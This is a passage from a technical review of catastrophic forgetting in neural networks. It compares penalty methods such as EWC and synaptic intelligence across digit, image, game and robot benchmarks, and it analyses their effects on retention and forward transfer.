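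Kirkpatrick and colleagues then lengthened the sequence to ten permutations and compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Earlier work had used dropout to reduce forgetting, with reasonable results on at most two permutations. To give dropout the best chance, they searched over many training settings and stopped training on a permutation when the error on all permutations so far kept rising. This stopping rule needs held-out data from old tasks, which would be unavailable in a strict task sequence. Even so, dropout alone did not scale to more tasks, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly.

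The Atari experiment was much harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten random sets of ten games from 19 that a deep Q-network (DQN) could learn to play at human level when trained on each game alone. A DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action. For each set, they ran the experiment with four random seeds. The agent trained on one game at a time, in random order, and returned to each game several times. The score for each game was 0 for random play and was capped at 1 for human-level play or better, so the highest possible total was 10.

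Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, so the total stayed below 1. EWC let it learn several games, but it scored less than ten separate DQNs would have.

The agent also had help from features other than the penalty:

- Each layer had biases and multiplicative gains specific to each game, so training on one game could not overwrite another game's values.
- A separate short-term replay buffer for each game stored past play for the agent to learn from.
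- A task-recognition model inferred from the screen which game the agent was playing.
- The network had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN.

Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly, so failure to recognize the game was not the main limit. The scores with and without EWC began to diverge when the agent returned to games that the penalty had already protected. This suggests that the penalty caused the difference, but the result comes from a network that also had some separate parameters for each game.

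### Synaptic intelligence and the size of the effect

Zenke and colleagues tested SI on Split MNIST, with a separate output head for each pair of digits. By the end of the five tasks, plain finetuning had reduced accuracy on the first two to about 50%, which is chance level. With SI, accuracy on them fell only slightly. On ten permutations of MNIST, SI kept high accuracy on the first permutation throughout and finished just below joint training. Its results were similar to EWC's, although they took the EWC curve from the original EWC paper rather than rerunning the method on their own network.

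Van de Ven and Tolias ran both methods on the same network, with 20 random seeds. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Permuted MNIST, identity unknown but irrelevant | Split MNIST, identity known |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 78.5% | 87.2% |
| EWC | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| SI | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Joint training | 97.6% | 99.7% |

On Permuted MNIST, plain finetuning ended 19 points below joint training. EWC recovered about 16 of those points and SI about 17.

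These results depend on a strong enough penalty. Several earlier papers reported poor results for EWC on Split MNIST, even when the task identity was known. Van de Ven and Tolias obtained good results with penalty strengths several orders of magnitude larger than researchers usually tried. They suggest that the importance values EWC assigns to parameters vanish on Split MNIST because telling two digits apart is so easy.

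The measured benefit also depends on the baseline. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) report that plain finetuning scored 98.1% on Split MNIST with known task identity, which left almost no forgetting to prevent. EWC scored 97.2% and SI 97.5%. Their baseline used ordinary gradient descent, while the penalty methods used the Adam optimiser. Van de Ven and Tolias used Adam for everything, which may partly explain why their baseline was 11 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder benchmark, the penalties closed only a small part of the gap between plain finetuning (28.0%) and joint training (82.0%), with EWC scoring 34.2% and SI 35.5%.

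### The 2025 replication

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They added Rotated MNIST, in which each task turns the digits by a different angle.

On three permutations, EWC again forgot less than plain finetuning or uniform L2, especially on the first task, but it sometimes learned the later tasks slightly less well. The replication did not fully match the original study's accuracy. Loke and colleagues list differences in tuning, architecture and computing budget as possible reasons, and also wonder whether the original study used undisclosed training tricks.

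The ten-task results were weaker. With ten permutations and ten passes through each task's data, EWC was clearly better than plain finetuning only on the first task. Plain finetuning forgot so little of the other tasks that the overall scores were similar. With ten rotations, from 0 to 90 degrees, EWC was noticeably better both on the first task and overall.

Two details of the training complicate these comparisons. In the three-task runs, plain finetuning and L2 used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, while EWC did not. Momentum makes the weights move further, so it may have increased forgetting in the baselines. Loke and colleagues also tried the original early-stopping rule and found that it ended useful training on most tasks after only two passes. Because the rule responded to forgetting of old tasks rather than overfitting on the new one, it reduced forgetting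 partly by cutting training short.

### What shuffled digits can measure

Permuted MNIST is a reasonable test of retention, because every permutation is as difficult as the original digits and any loss of accuracy on an old one must come from later training. But it is of little use for measuring forward transfer. Shuffling the pixels destroys the strokes and curves that make up a digit, so what the first layer learns about one arrangement does not help with the next. Zenke and colleagues found that the importances of first-layer weights were uncorrelated between permutations. Only the later layers, which lead to the same ten labels in every task, could reuse much of what they learn.

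Learning without Forgetting tries to preserve the old network's outputs on the new task's images. In van de Ven and Tolias's comparison, it outperformed EWC on Split MNIST in all three settings, but on Permuted MNIST it scored 72.6%, below even plain finetuning, presumably because images from one permutation carry no information about another. Few real task sequences have such unrelated inputs. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) argues that Permuted MNIST has fundamental flaws and is an unreliable indicator of continual learning ability.

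The usual version of the test also doesn't require the network to identify the permutation, because every permutation has the same ten answers. When van de Ven and Tolias required it to identify both the permutation and the digit, EWC's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 25.0% and SI's from 95.3% to 29.3%. Joint training still reached 97.6% on this harder version.

### The missing comparison between old and new classes

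In *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) give a formal argument against relying on penalties alone when classes never appear together in training. A classifier turns each image into a list of features, then scores each class by multiplying the features by that class's output weights and adding up the results. It chooses the class with the highest score.

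Training on the first task makes each image score higher for its correct class than for the other classes in that task. Even if a penalty preserves this ordering perfectly, the network can still score an old image higher for a new class than for its own, and so misclassify it when choosing among the classes of both tasks. Training cannot detect or correct this error, because the new classes' output weights do not exist during the first task and the old images are no longer available during the second.

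Lesort and colleagues give an example with four images, each described by two features. The first task has class 0, with features (−1, 1), and class 1, with features (1, 1). Output weights of (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them. The second task has class 2, at (0, −2), and class 3, at (−3, −2), and the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3) separate those. The old weights never change. These are the resulting scores:

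| Image | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

If the network is given the task, it compares only two scores and gets every image right. If it has to compare all four, it gets every image wrong, even though it has forgotten nothing. Training on the second task could have corrected the errors on classes 2 and 3, because their images and all four sets of weights were available, but it had no data to correct the errors on classes 0 and 1.

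The same problem affects the features a network learns. If it first learns to tell white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs, it can solve both tasks using only colour. Nothing in the training encourages it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and a penalty would just preserve the colour features.

The argument shows only that a penalty can't guarantee correct comparisons between tasks. Some may still be correct, because an old image may happen to score low for the new classes. This is more likely if the features already separate the classes well.

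### Experiments on class discrimination

To test the argument, Lesort and colleagues trained a network on three datasets in turn: MNIST digits, clothing and handwritten Japanese characters, with ten classes each. They compared EWC, a variant called EWC-KFAC that accounts for some interactions between weights, and orthogonal gradient descent, which restricts the direction of updates. When the network was given the dataset each image came from, all three methods clearly outperformed plain finetuning. When it had to classify images among all 30 classes, they did little better than plain finetuning. EWC-KFAC had a small, unstable advantage but remained far behind a network that replayed 100 stored images per class.

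Lesort and colleagues chose the penalty strengths for the easier setting and reused them in the harder one, which may have put the penalties at a disadvantage. But van de Ven and Tolias searched for the best strength and still reported 20% accuracy for EWC on class-incremental Split MNIST, and SI did no better.

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and Kira, 2018) shows that the missing output weights can greatly affect EWC's accuracy. On class-incremental Permuted MNIST, EWC scored 26.3% when the network gained outputs as new classes arrived, and 92.0% when it had outputs for every class from the start and included them all in training on the first task. A likely reason is that the network could learn early on to give old images low scores for future classes, and EWC could then protect what it had learned. On Split MNIST, however, EWC scored about 20% either way. Different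 digits share many strokes, so learning a new digit can easily raise that digit's score on images of old ones.

De Haan and colleagues also point out that when a network trains on an image of a new class, the gradient raises that class's output and lowers the outputs of the old classes. The part that lowers the old outputs differs from image to image, but a penalty's gradient depends only on the current parameters. It is therefore the same for every image and can offset only the average effect.

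If this is correct, better importance estimates should not solve the problem. De Haan and colleagues tested this on the first two tasks of Split MNIST, using a network small enough to calculate the full Fisher matrix. The full matrix protected the old task better than EWC's diagonal did. But the loss on both tasks' classes together still fell at first and then rose, as with ordinary EWC.

### Where penalties stand in 2026

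Recent results for networks trained from scratch are still poor. Liu and Chang split CIFAR-100 into 5 and 20 equal tasks, as well as 10. EWC scored 17.8% with 5 tasks and 5.5% with 20, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last task's classes. EWC-DR scored 46.9% and 18.0%. Better importance estimates can therefore help more than de Haan and colleagues' analysis suggests, although the benefit shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

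In De Haan and colleagues' comparison on class-incremental Split MNIST, EWC scored 19.8% and SI 19.7%, against 19.3% for plain finetuning and 98.2% for joint training. A replay method with only 200 stored examples scored 71.1%. Their new method turns the EWC penalty into a signal that adjusts each unit's activity separately for every image, and it scored 51.4% without storing any examples. But the network's activity must settle into a stable state at each training step, which makes the method too slow for large networks.

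Penalties work much better when the network starts with good features. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined EWC with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model's weights and learns a small correction to them as the product of two thin matrices. EWC-LoRA penalises the resulting weight changes, then merges the correction into the model after each task. They used an image model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and required it to choose among all the classes learned so far. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 and three more varied image collections.

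| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 79.1% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| LoRA without a penalty | 83.0% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.9% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 59.9% |
| Joint training | 92.8% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

The difference between the two LoRA rows is the fairest measure of the penalty's effect. EWC closed about half of the gap between ordinary LoRA and joint training on the first three datasets, and about 80% of it on ImageNet-A. Zheng and colleagues also measured retention, the share of each task's best accuracy that remained at the end. On ImageNet-R, the penalty raised retention from 78.6% to 95.6%, but it lowered accuracy on each new task just after training from 99.6% to 93.2%, relative to a model finetuned on that task alone. On CIFAR-100, it raised retention from 87.6% to 94.5% and lowered new-task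 accuracy by less than one point.

Most of the accuracy on CIFAR-100 came from the pretrained model, since even plain finetuning reached 79.1%. But pretraining does not always make a penalty effective. De Haan and colleagues also used a pretrained image network for Split CIFAR-10, but froze it and trained only a small classifier on top. EWC reached 95.5% when the network was given the task and 20.9% when it had to infer it. The two experiments used different pretrained models and trained different parts of them, so we cannot tell from them how good the starting features must be before a penalty becomes useful.

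## Forward transfer: how it is measured and how the penalties score

A network that retains its old tasks does not necessarily learn a new one any better. To measure forward transfer, researchers also train a fresh network on the new task alone, then compare how quickly the two networks learned it or how well they performed on it at the end.

### Speed of learning and final accuracy

The Continual World benchmark measures speed. Wołczyk and colleagues test a simulated robot's success rate on a task throughout training and take the area under the resulting curve, which is the average success rate over the whole training period. The transfer score for that task is

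(area after earlier tasks − area alone) / (1 − area alone)

Suppose a fresh network climbs steadily from 0% to 100% success over the first 400,000 of a million training steps and then stays there. The area under its success curve is 0.8. A network that has already learned other tasks needs 600,000 steps for the same climb, so its area is 0.7. Its transfer score is (0.7 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = −0.5.

The highest possible score is 1, for a network that succeeds from the first step, but the lowest depends on the task. A network that never learns the task scores −4 if training on that task alone gives an area under the success curve of 0.8, and −0.25 if it gives 0.2. In Continual World, a replay method that learned neither task scored −2.92 on pushing an object and −0.24 on placing one on a shelf. Low scores on a few easy tasks can therefore dominate an average.

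The second measure compares final accuracy. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) introduced CTrL, a set of image-classification sequences. Its transfer score is the network's accuracy on the last task of a sequence minus the accuracy of a fresh network trained only on that task. In the example above, both networks end at 100%, so this score would be zero. The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A network that reaches 80% at once and never improves has an area of 0.8, so its speed score is zero, but its final accuracy is 20 points below the fresh network's.

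A negative score on either measure means the model did worse on the new task than if it had learned that task alone, but does not identify the cause. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of real robots, averages the CTrL difference over every task after the first and interprets a negative result as a loss of plasticity. Veniat and colleagues allow for another cause, interference from unrelated earlier tasks.

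Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call the area measure standard for benchmarks in which an agent learns by trial and error. They warn against confusing it with zero-shot transfer, which is performance on a task before training on it. Other researchers freeze the network and test how well a simple classifier can learn the new task from its features.

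### Continual World: little forgetting, slower learning

Continual World consists of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as using a hammer, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg. Each network learns the ten tasks in a fixed order and then repeats the sequence, training for a million steps on each task each time. The input is a list of positions for the gripper, the objects and the goal. Every task has its own output layer, and a repeated task gets a new one.

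The learning algorithm trains two networks, an actor that chooses the robot's movements and a critic that estimates how good they are. Wołczyk and colleagues applied the penalties only to the actor, because EWC performed much worse when it also restricted the critic. They ran each method with 20 random seeds. The table shows results averaged over all 20 stages.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
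|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Uniform L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

All three penalties almost eliminated forgetting, but the networks that used them learned new tasks more slowly than fresh networks. The uniform penalty slowed learning most and EWC least. Plain finetuning learned new tasks faster than a fresh network but then forgot nearly all of them. PackNet, which freezes part of the network after each task, matched finetuning's transfer without forgetting, so protecting old tasks does not have to make new ones harder to learn.

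To estimate how much transfer was possible, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network on each of the ten tasks and then finetuned it separately on each of the ten. For every task in the main sequence, they took the transfer from the most helpful earlier task. These values averaged 0.46, more than twice what any method achieved. A network that combined what it had learned from several tasks could in principle do better.

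The same pairs suggest that transfer depends more on the task being learned than on the one before it. The average score for each second task, taken across all first tasks, ranged from −0.05 for pushing an object to 0.59 for pushing one back, while the average for each first task ranged only from 0.20 to 0.39.

The pushing task also has a large effect on EWC's overall score. EWC scored −0.81 on it the first time and −1.83 the second, which together make up about 70% of the total shortfall. Without that task, EWC's average would be about −0.06, close to no transfer, but finetuning's would rise to about 0.27, so EWC would still be far behind. The gap between EWC and finetuning is therefore more reliable than the negative sign of EWC's score.

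### Keeping a useful skill through an unrelated task

A network that forgets a skill should not be able to use it later, so preventing forgetting might be expected to improve transfer in long sequences of tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A helps with C much more than B does. A network that remembers A should learn C at least as quickly after A and B as after A alone.

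| Training before task C | Average transfer to C |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.57 |
| B only | 0.06 |
| A then B, plain finetuning | 0.40 |
| A then B, PackNet | 0.19 |
| A then B, EWC | 0.08 |

EWC did about as well as if the network had never learned A. Plain finetuning kept most of the benefit, even though it normally forgets a task almost completely. In one sequence, the robot learned to close a faucet, then to place an object on a shelf, then to unplug a peg. Transfer from the faucet task alone was 0.79. With the shelf task in between, it was 0.74 for finetuning and 0.05 for EWC.

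The finetuned network must have retained something useful from task A that its success rate on A did not reflect. EWC can preserve knowledge of A but make the network hard to adapt because of the penalty.

EWC beat finetuning in only two of the eight sequences. In one of them, the robot learned to use a hammer, then to close a window, then to close a faucet. Finetuning kept almost none of the benefit of the hammer task, scoring 0.06, while EWC scored 0.20 and direct transfer scored 0.64. A penalty can therefore help when the middle task would otherwise destroy what the network needs later.

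### Learning the same tasks a second time

All of the methods in the table below did worse in the second half of the main sequence than in the first, even though transfer should be easiest in the second half, which repeats tasks the network has already learned. The last column gives results for a single pass through the ten tasks, averaged over 20 random orders. For finetuning and PackNet, the first two columns give the averages that Wołczyk and colleagues report. For the penalties, they give averages of the published scores for the individual tasks.

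| Method | First pass | Second pass | One pass, random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Uniform L2 | −0.64 | −0.86 | −0.73 |
| MAS | −0.36 | −0.68 | −0.65 |
| EWC | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PackNet | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

EWC's transfer was close to zero on the first pass, so most of its poor overall score comes from the second. This is surprising because EWC had hardly forgotten the tasks by then. The network had to relearn part of each task because its output layers were new, but its internal features should still have helped.

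Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lost plasticity, or that something about learning by trial and error may have interfered. The penalties cannot be the only cause, because forward transfer also fell under plain finetuning, from 0.32 to 0.08. It fell further under EWC, by about 0.41.

A separate test at least partly supports the second explanation. When a network learned a task and then immediately repeated it, average transfer was 0.38. At the start of each task, the standard procedure deletes the robot's stored experience and makes it move at random for 10,000 steps. In a version with one output layer, keeping the stored experience raised transfer from 0.38 to 0.58, and letting the robot use its existing skills instead of moving at random raised it to 0.61. Some of the missing transfer comes from how the robot collects data after a change of task, and better importance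 estimates in EWC would not recover it.

### The effect of tuning and task order

Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise the final success rate averaged over all tasks, which affects what the transfer scores mean. A network that can perform only the last of the main sequence's 20 stages scores 0.05, the same as finetuning. Tuning for this average therefore favours penalties strong enough to prevent nearly all forgetting, even if they slow down new learning.

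A weaker penalty would probably have given better transfer and more forgetting. At zero strength, EWC is plain finetuning, which had a transfer score of 0.20. EWC's score of −0.17 is therefore the result for a single penalty strength, chosen mainly for retention. Wołczyk and colleagues did not report how much transfer EWC could achieve at a fixed, acceptable level of forgetting, which would be a more useful comparison for someone who cares about both.

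The way the researchers chose hyperparameters may also have favoured finetuning. They ran only finetuning to select the learning rate and other settings shared by all the methods, and measured how well it performed at the end of each task's training. The best learning rate for an unrestricted network may not be the best for a network under a penalty.

Task order also affected the scores. The standard order happened to suit EWC, which scored −0.45 and −0.54 in two other orders with the same settings. Its average over 20 random orders was −0.31 (90% confidence interval −0.43 to −0.18), so the slower learning was not due to one unlucky order.

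Separate output layers also helped transfer. When all ten tasks shared one output layer and the network received the task's identity as an input, EWC's transfer fell from 0.02 to −0.25, even after the researchers retuned the penalty strength. Finetuning's transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.16. A new output layer gives the network some parameters that no penalty restrains. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the best penalty strength was ten times higher with separate output layers.

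### CTrL: large gains and large losses from the same penalty

Veniat and colleagues designed their sequences to vary how the last task relates to the first. Four of the five short sequences have six tasks, of which the first and last are related and the four in between use unrelated image collections. The fifth has five tasks, all unrelated. The network is always given the identity of the current task.

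The table gives the transfer to the last task. A value of 0.33 means a gain of 33 percentage points over learning the task alone. Two of the baselines give each task a new output layer on top of a "trunk", the layers that all tasks use. One baseline freezes the trunk after the first task, while the other keeps training it.

| Last task | Accuracy alone | Plain finetuning | Online EWC | New output layer, frozen trunk | New output layer, trained trunk |
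|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task again, with 400 examples instead of 4,000 | 36% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| First task with new background colours, 50 examples | 60% | −0.03 | 0.27 | −0.21 | 0.02 |
| First task with shuffled labels, 400 examples | 37% | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| First task again, with 4,000 examples instead of 400 | 71% | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| Unrelated task, 4,000 examples | 71% | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.15 |

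On the first three sequences, online EWC greatly improved learning. In the first, the network trained on 4,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and reached 72% accuracy. After four unrelated tasks, it returned to the same classes with 400 photographs. Online EWC then reached 69%, compared with 36% for a network trained from scratch and 37% for plain finetuning, which had lost almost all the benefit of the first task.

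Online EWC did much worse than a fresh network on the last two sequences. In the fourth, the network began with only 400 CIFAR-10 photographs and later received 4,000. The extra data should have let it replace its poor early solution with a much better one, but it reached only 40% accuracy, against 71% for a fresh network. In the other sequence, where all the tasks were unrelated, it reached 28% and also retained the earlier tasks poorly, losing an average of 17 points on them.

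On four of the five sequences, online EWC scores within 0.04 of the baseline with a frozen trunk, which helps to explain these results. The main results table in Veniat and colleagues' paper labels this baseline "New-head", and the matching entries in the appendix show that its trunk was frozen. The EWC penalty was apparently so strong that the network behaved almost as if its features could not change. This helps when the old features suit the new task and there is too little data to learn better ones, but is a serious handicap otherwise.

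The second sequence is the exception. Its digits were the same as in the first task, but the background colours were different. The frozen trunk could not adapt to the new colours and scored −0.21, while online EWC scored 0.27. A network with a new input layer and everything above it frozen did slightly better, at 0.35. The penalty therefore has an advantage over freezing, because EWC could make some of the necessary changes near the input without anyone choosing in advance which layer to free.

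The amount of data seems to affect EWC's transfer at least as much as how related the tasks are. The first and fourth sequences use the same image collections in the same order and differ only in which of the two CIFAR-10 tasks has more data, yet EWC's transfer changed from 0.33 to −0.31. The fourth and fifth sequences both end with 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and having seen the same classes before made a difference of only 0.12. None of the short sequences ends with an unrelated task that has little data, so these results cannot fully separate the two effects.

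As in Continual World, the penalty strength affects the results. Veniat and colleagues tuned most methods one task at a time, using only that task's data. This does not work for EWC, because the strength that gives the best accuracy on the current task is usually close to zero, and the network then forgets earlier tasks. They therefore tuned EWC on each whole sequence, which they acknowledge gave it an unfair advantage. The losses on the last two sequences occurred despite that advantage.

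### Why the two benchmarks disagree about finetuning

In the three-task robot sequences, finetuning kept most of the benefit of an early task and EWC kept almost none. The reverse happened on CTrL's first three sequences. Several differences between the benchmarks could account for this.

The amount of new data is probably the most important factor. A robot with a million steps of practice can learn most of what it needs from the new task itself. Its earlier training mainly gives it a head start, and a penalty that slows every change can easily cancel that out. A classifier with 400 photographs can fit them quickly, but it needs good features from earlier training to recognise new images correctly, and training on four unrelated tasks can destroy those features if nothing protects them.

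The measures add to this difference. The area score counts every step of delay against EWC, even if the robot eventually performs perfectly, while the CTrL score ignores how long training took. The task sequences also differ. CTrL's first three sequences end with a close variant of the first task, so the network already contains a good solution. Most of the three-task robot sequences end with a different task, which requires the network to change what it has learned.

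### Synaptic intelligence on photographs

Neither Continual World nor CTrL includes SI in its main results. The review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the methods tested in Continual World and in two game-based benchmarks, CORA and COOM. All three lists include EWC, but none includes SI. Benzing found that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, so SI might behave like MAS on the robot tasks, but the evidence comes from image classification.

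The best direct evidence comes from the original SI paper. Zenke and colleagues used SI to train a network on all of CIFAR-10 and then on five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for each task. They compared this network with one trained by plain finetuning and with fresh networks that each learned a single task, and they repeated every run five times.

On each of the five CIFAR-100 tasks, the SI network's final accuracy on held-out images was significantly higher than a fresh network's or about the same. The comparison is demanding because the SI network trained on other tasks after most of these and could forget them, while the fresh networks could not. The exception was the first task, CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100 and had no earlier training to benefit from.

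The fresh networks were more accurate on the training images, but they were overfitting, learning details that did not apply to new images. SI's advantage therefore came from better generalisation with limited data, much like online EWC's gains on the first three CTrL sequences.

However, the experiment does not show that the penalty itself caused the transfer. SI beat plain finetuning on every task except the last, the only one that neither method had a chance to forget. Finetuning had forgotten some of what it learned on the earlier tasks, so its lower scores there could reflect poor retention. Starting from a trained network may have been enough to produce the transfer.

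A second experiment by Zenke and colleagues gives better evidence for an effect of the penalty. They trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. After training, accuracy on the second set was about 4.5 percentage points higher with SI than with finetuning. The difference was consistent over ten runs and a hundredfold range of penalty strengths.

Zenke and colleagues interpret this as improved transfer, because the penalty keeps the network close to a solution that was useful for similar images. Another possible explanation is that any restriction on the weights would have reduced overfitting. Zenke and colleagues did not include a comparison with a uniform L2 penalty, which could help separate the two explanations.

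### Newer tests in games and robotics

In recent benchmarks, too, some penalties preserve old skills but slow new learning, though the version of the penalty makes a large difference. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents that cook and deliver soup together in a simulated kitchen, with a different layout for each new task. In the easiest layouts, one agent can often do the job alone, while the hardest may force the two to pass ingredients across a counter. The table shows transfer by the area measure at three difficulty levels.

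| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.59 |
| EWC | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.71 |
| MAS | −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| Online EWC | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| Online MAS | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Even agents trained with plain finetuning learned new kitchens more slowly than fresh agents did, so the penalties cannot be the whole cause of the negative scores. Ordinary EWC and MAS made transfer worse, although the difference between MAS and finetuning on the hard layouts is within the margin of error. Online EWC improved on finetuning at every difficulty level and still had almost no forgetting. One plausible reason is that its protection of old tasks fades, so the network stays more adaptable over a long sequence. Online MAS had the best transfer of the five methods, but on the medium and hard layouts it also forgot much more than the other penalties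 did.

The sizes of these scores need some caution because the area formula was designed for success rates, which never exceed 1. Tomilin and colleagues instead divide the number of soups delivered by the number a single agent could deliver with perfect play, so a good pair can score above 1. The average final score with online EWC was 1.61 on the easy layouts. If the area for a fresh pair were above 1, the formula's denominator would be negative and faster learning would produce a negative transfer score.

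Transfer can be much higher when tasks differ only slightly. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) tested agents whose set of available actions changed between three, five and seven. EWC's average transfer was 0.43, against 0.48 for finetuning, a difference within the combined error margins. Finetuning caused very little forgetting, with an average loss of 0.03, so the tasks were probably compatible enough that a penalty had little forgetting to prevent and did little to obstruct new learning. The study reports transfer separately for each pair of action sets, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from Continual World or MEAL.

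In most of these benchmarks, every new task contains something the network has never seen, so a poor transfer score could mean that the network failed to reuse old knowledge, or that it reused it well but struggled with the new part. Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, designed sequences of robot tasks to separate these two abilities. The last task in each sequence combines skills from the earlier ones. For example, a robot might learn to pick up a cube, then to place one, and finally to do both. Some sequences recombine familiar movements, some recombine familiar objects, and some recombine both.

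The networks in this benchmark are world models, which predict how the robot's actions will change its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested finetuning, EWC, replay and PackNet on two standard world models. They applied these methods only to the parts that predict the surroundings, and gave each task new components for choosing actions and estimating rewards. They also tested a modular world model that adds prediction modules for each task and can still use the old ones. The modular model balanced reuse and forgetting better than the conventional methods, but no method fully solved the problem, even though the final tasks were built from skills the robot had already practised.

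## Why a protected network can learn a new task badly

A network protected by EWC may learn a new task more slowly or less well than a fresh network for several reasons. The features it kept from old tasks may suit the new task poorly. The features may be useful, but the penalty may stop the network from adapting them. Crude importance estimates may cause the penalty to restrict parameters that could safely change. The cause may also be unrelated to the penalty, as when a robot explores badly at the start of each task. These problems need different remedies. Better importance estimates, for example, will not improve the robot's exploration.

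### The anchor as a guess about the new task

In the derivation of EWC, the penalty is a prior, a belief about the parameters held before seeing any of the new data. A prior helps learning when it is roughly right and data are scarce, but harms it when the prior is both strong and wrong.

A model with one parameter is enough to show this. Suppose the new task provides n examples, y₁ to yₙ, each equal to the parameter's best value plus random noise with a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the best estimate is the average of the examples, and its expected squared error is 1/n. Now add a penalty with stiffness s and an anchor a, which lies a distance d from the best value. Training minimises

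½ Σᵢ(yᵢ − θ)² + (s/2)(θ − a)²

The minimum is at θ = (nȳ + sa)/(n + s), where ȳ is the average of the examples. The anchor therefore counts as s extra examples, all with the value a. The expected squared error becomes

(n + s²d²)/(n + s)²

The n in the numerator comes from noise in the data, and s²d² comes from the pull towards the anchor. With five examples and a stiffness of 10, the penalty reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.04 if the anchor is at a distance of 0.2, but raises it to 1.8 if the distance is 2. The penalty helps whenever d² is less than 2/s + 1/n, which here means a distance below about 0.63.

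More data should eventually outweigh a bad anchor if the loss sums over the examples, as the formula above assumes. Deep learning software usually averages over them instead, so a fixed penalty gains weight relative to each example as the dataset grows. The error is then (1/n + s²d²)/(1 + s)². The table compares a summed loss with s = 10 and an averaged loss with s = 2, which are equivalent at five examples.

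| Examples | No penalty | Summed, d = 0.2 | Summed, d = 2 | Averaged, d = 0.2 | Averaged, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.0014 | 0.018 | 1.78 |

With a summed loss, the harm from the distant anchor has almost disappeared by 1,000 examples, but with an averaged loss the error never falls below 1.78, however much data the new task has. Even the good anchor stops helping at 50 examples and does harm beyond that.

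The CTrL results fit this pattern, since online EWC helped when the last task had 400 photographs and hurt when it had 4,000. The anchor was probably also worse in the second case, because the first task had so little data.

### What importance leaves out

In the one-parameter model, the best stiffness for the new task alone is 1/d², which is 25 for the anchor at distance 0.2 and 0.25 for the anchor at distance 2. The error is then 1/(n + 1/d²), which is always below the 1/n error without a penalty, so even a distant anchor doesn't increase the error if the penalty is weak enough. However, this stiffness is hard to choose in advance because nobody knows d before learning the new task.

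EWC sets the right stiffness if the same parameter value is best for both tasks. The anchor then differs from that value only because of noise in the old data. If the anchor is the average of ten old examples, its expected squared distance from the best value is 1/10, so the best stiffness is 10. EWC uses the curvature of the old task's summed loss as importance, and that curvature is also 10.

Protecting a parameter can hurt learning if the new task needs a different value. The importance estimate can't show whether changing the parameter would help, because it measures only how much the old task relied on it. Suppose two parameters both have a stiffness of 10, and the new task needs to move one by 0.2 and the other by 2. With five examples, the penalty raises their combined error from 0.4 to 1.84.

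### Testing the features before the penalty acts

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, object to the usual way of measuring transfer, which relies on scores from training on the new task. Methods such as EWC restrict that training to protect old tasks, so a low score may reflect the restriction even if what the network learned earlier would be very useful. Chen and colleagues argue that a measure of transfer should not depend on such restrictions.

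Their alternative, few-shot probing, tests the network just before it starts a new task:

1. Freeze all the layers that produce the network's features.
2. Take a few labelled examples of each new class, such as 5, 10 or 20.
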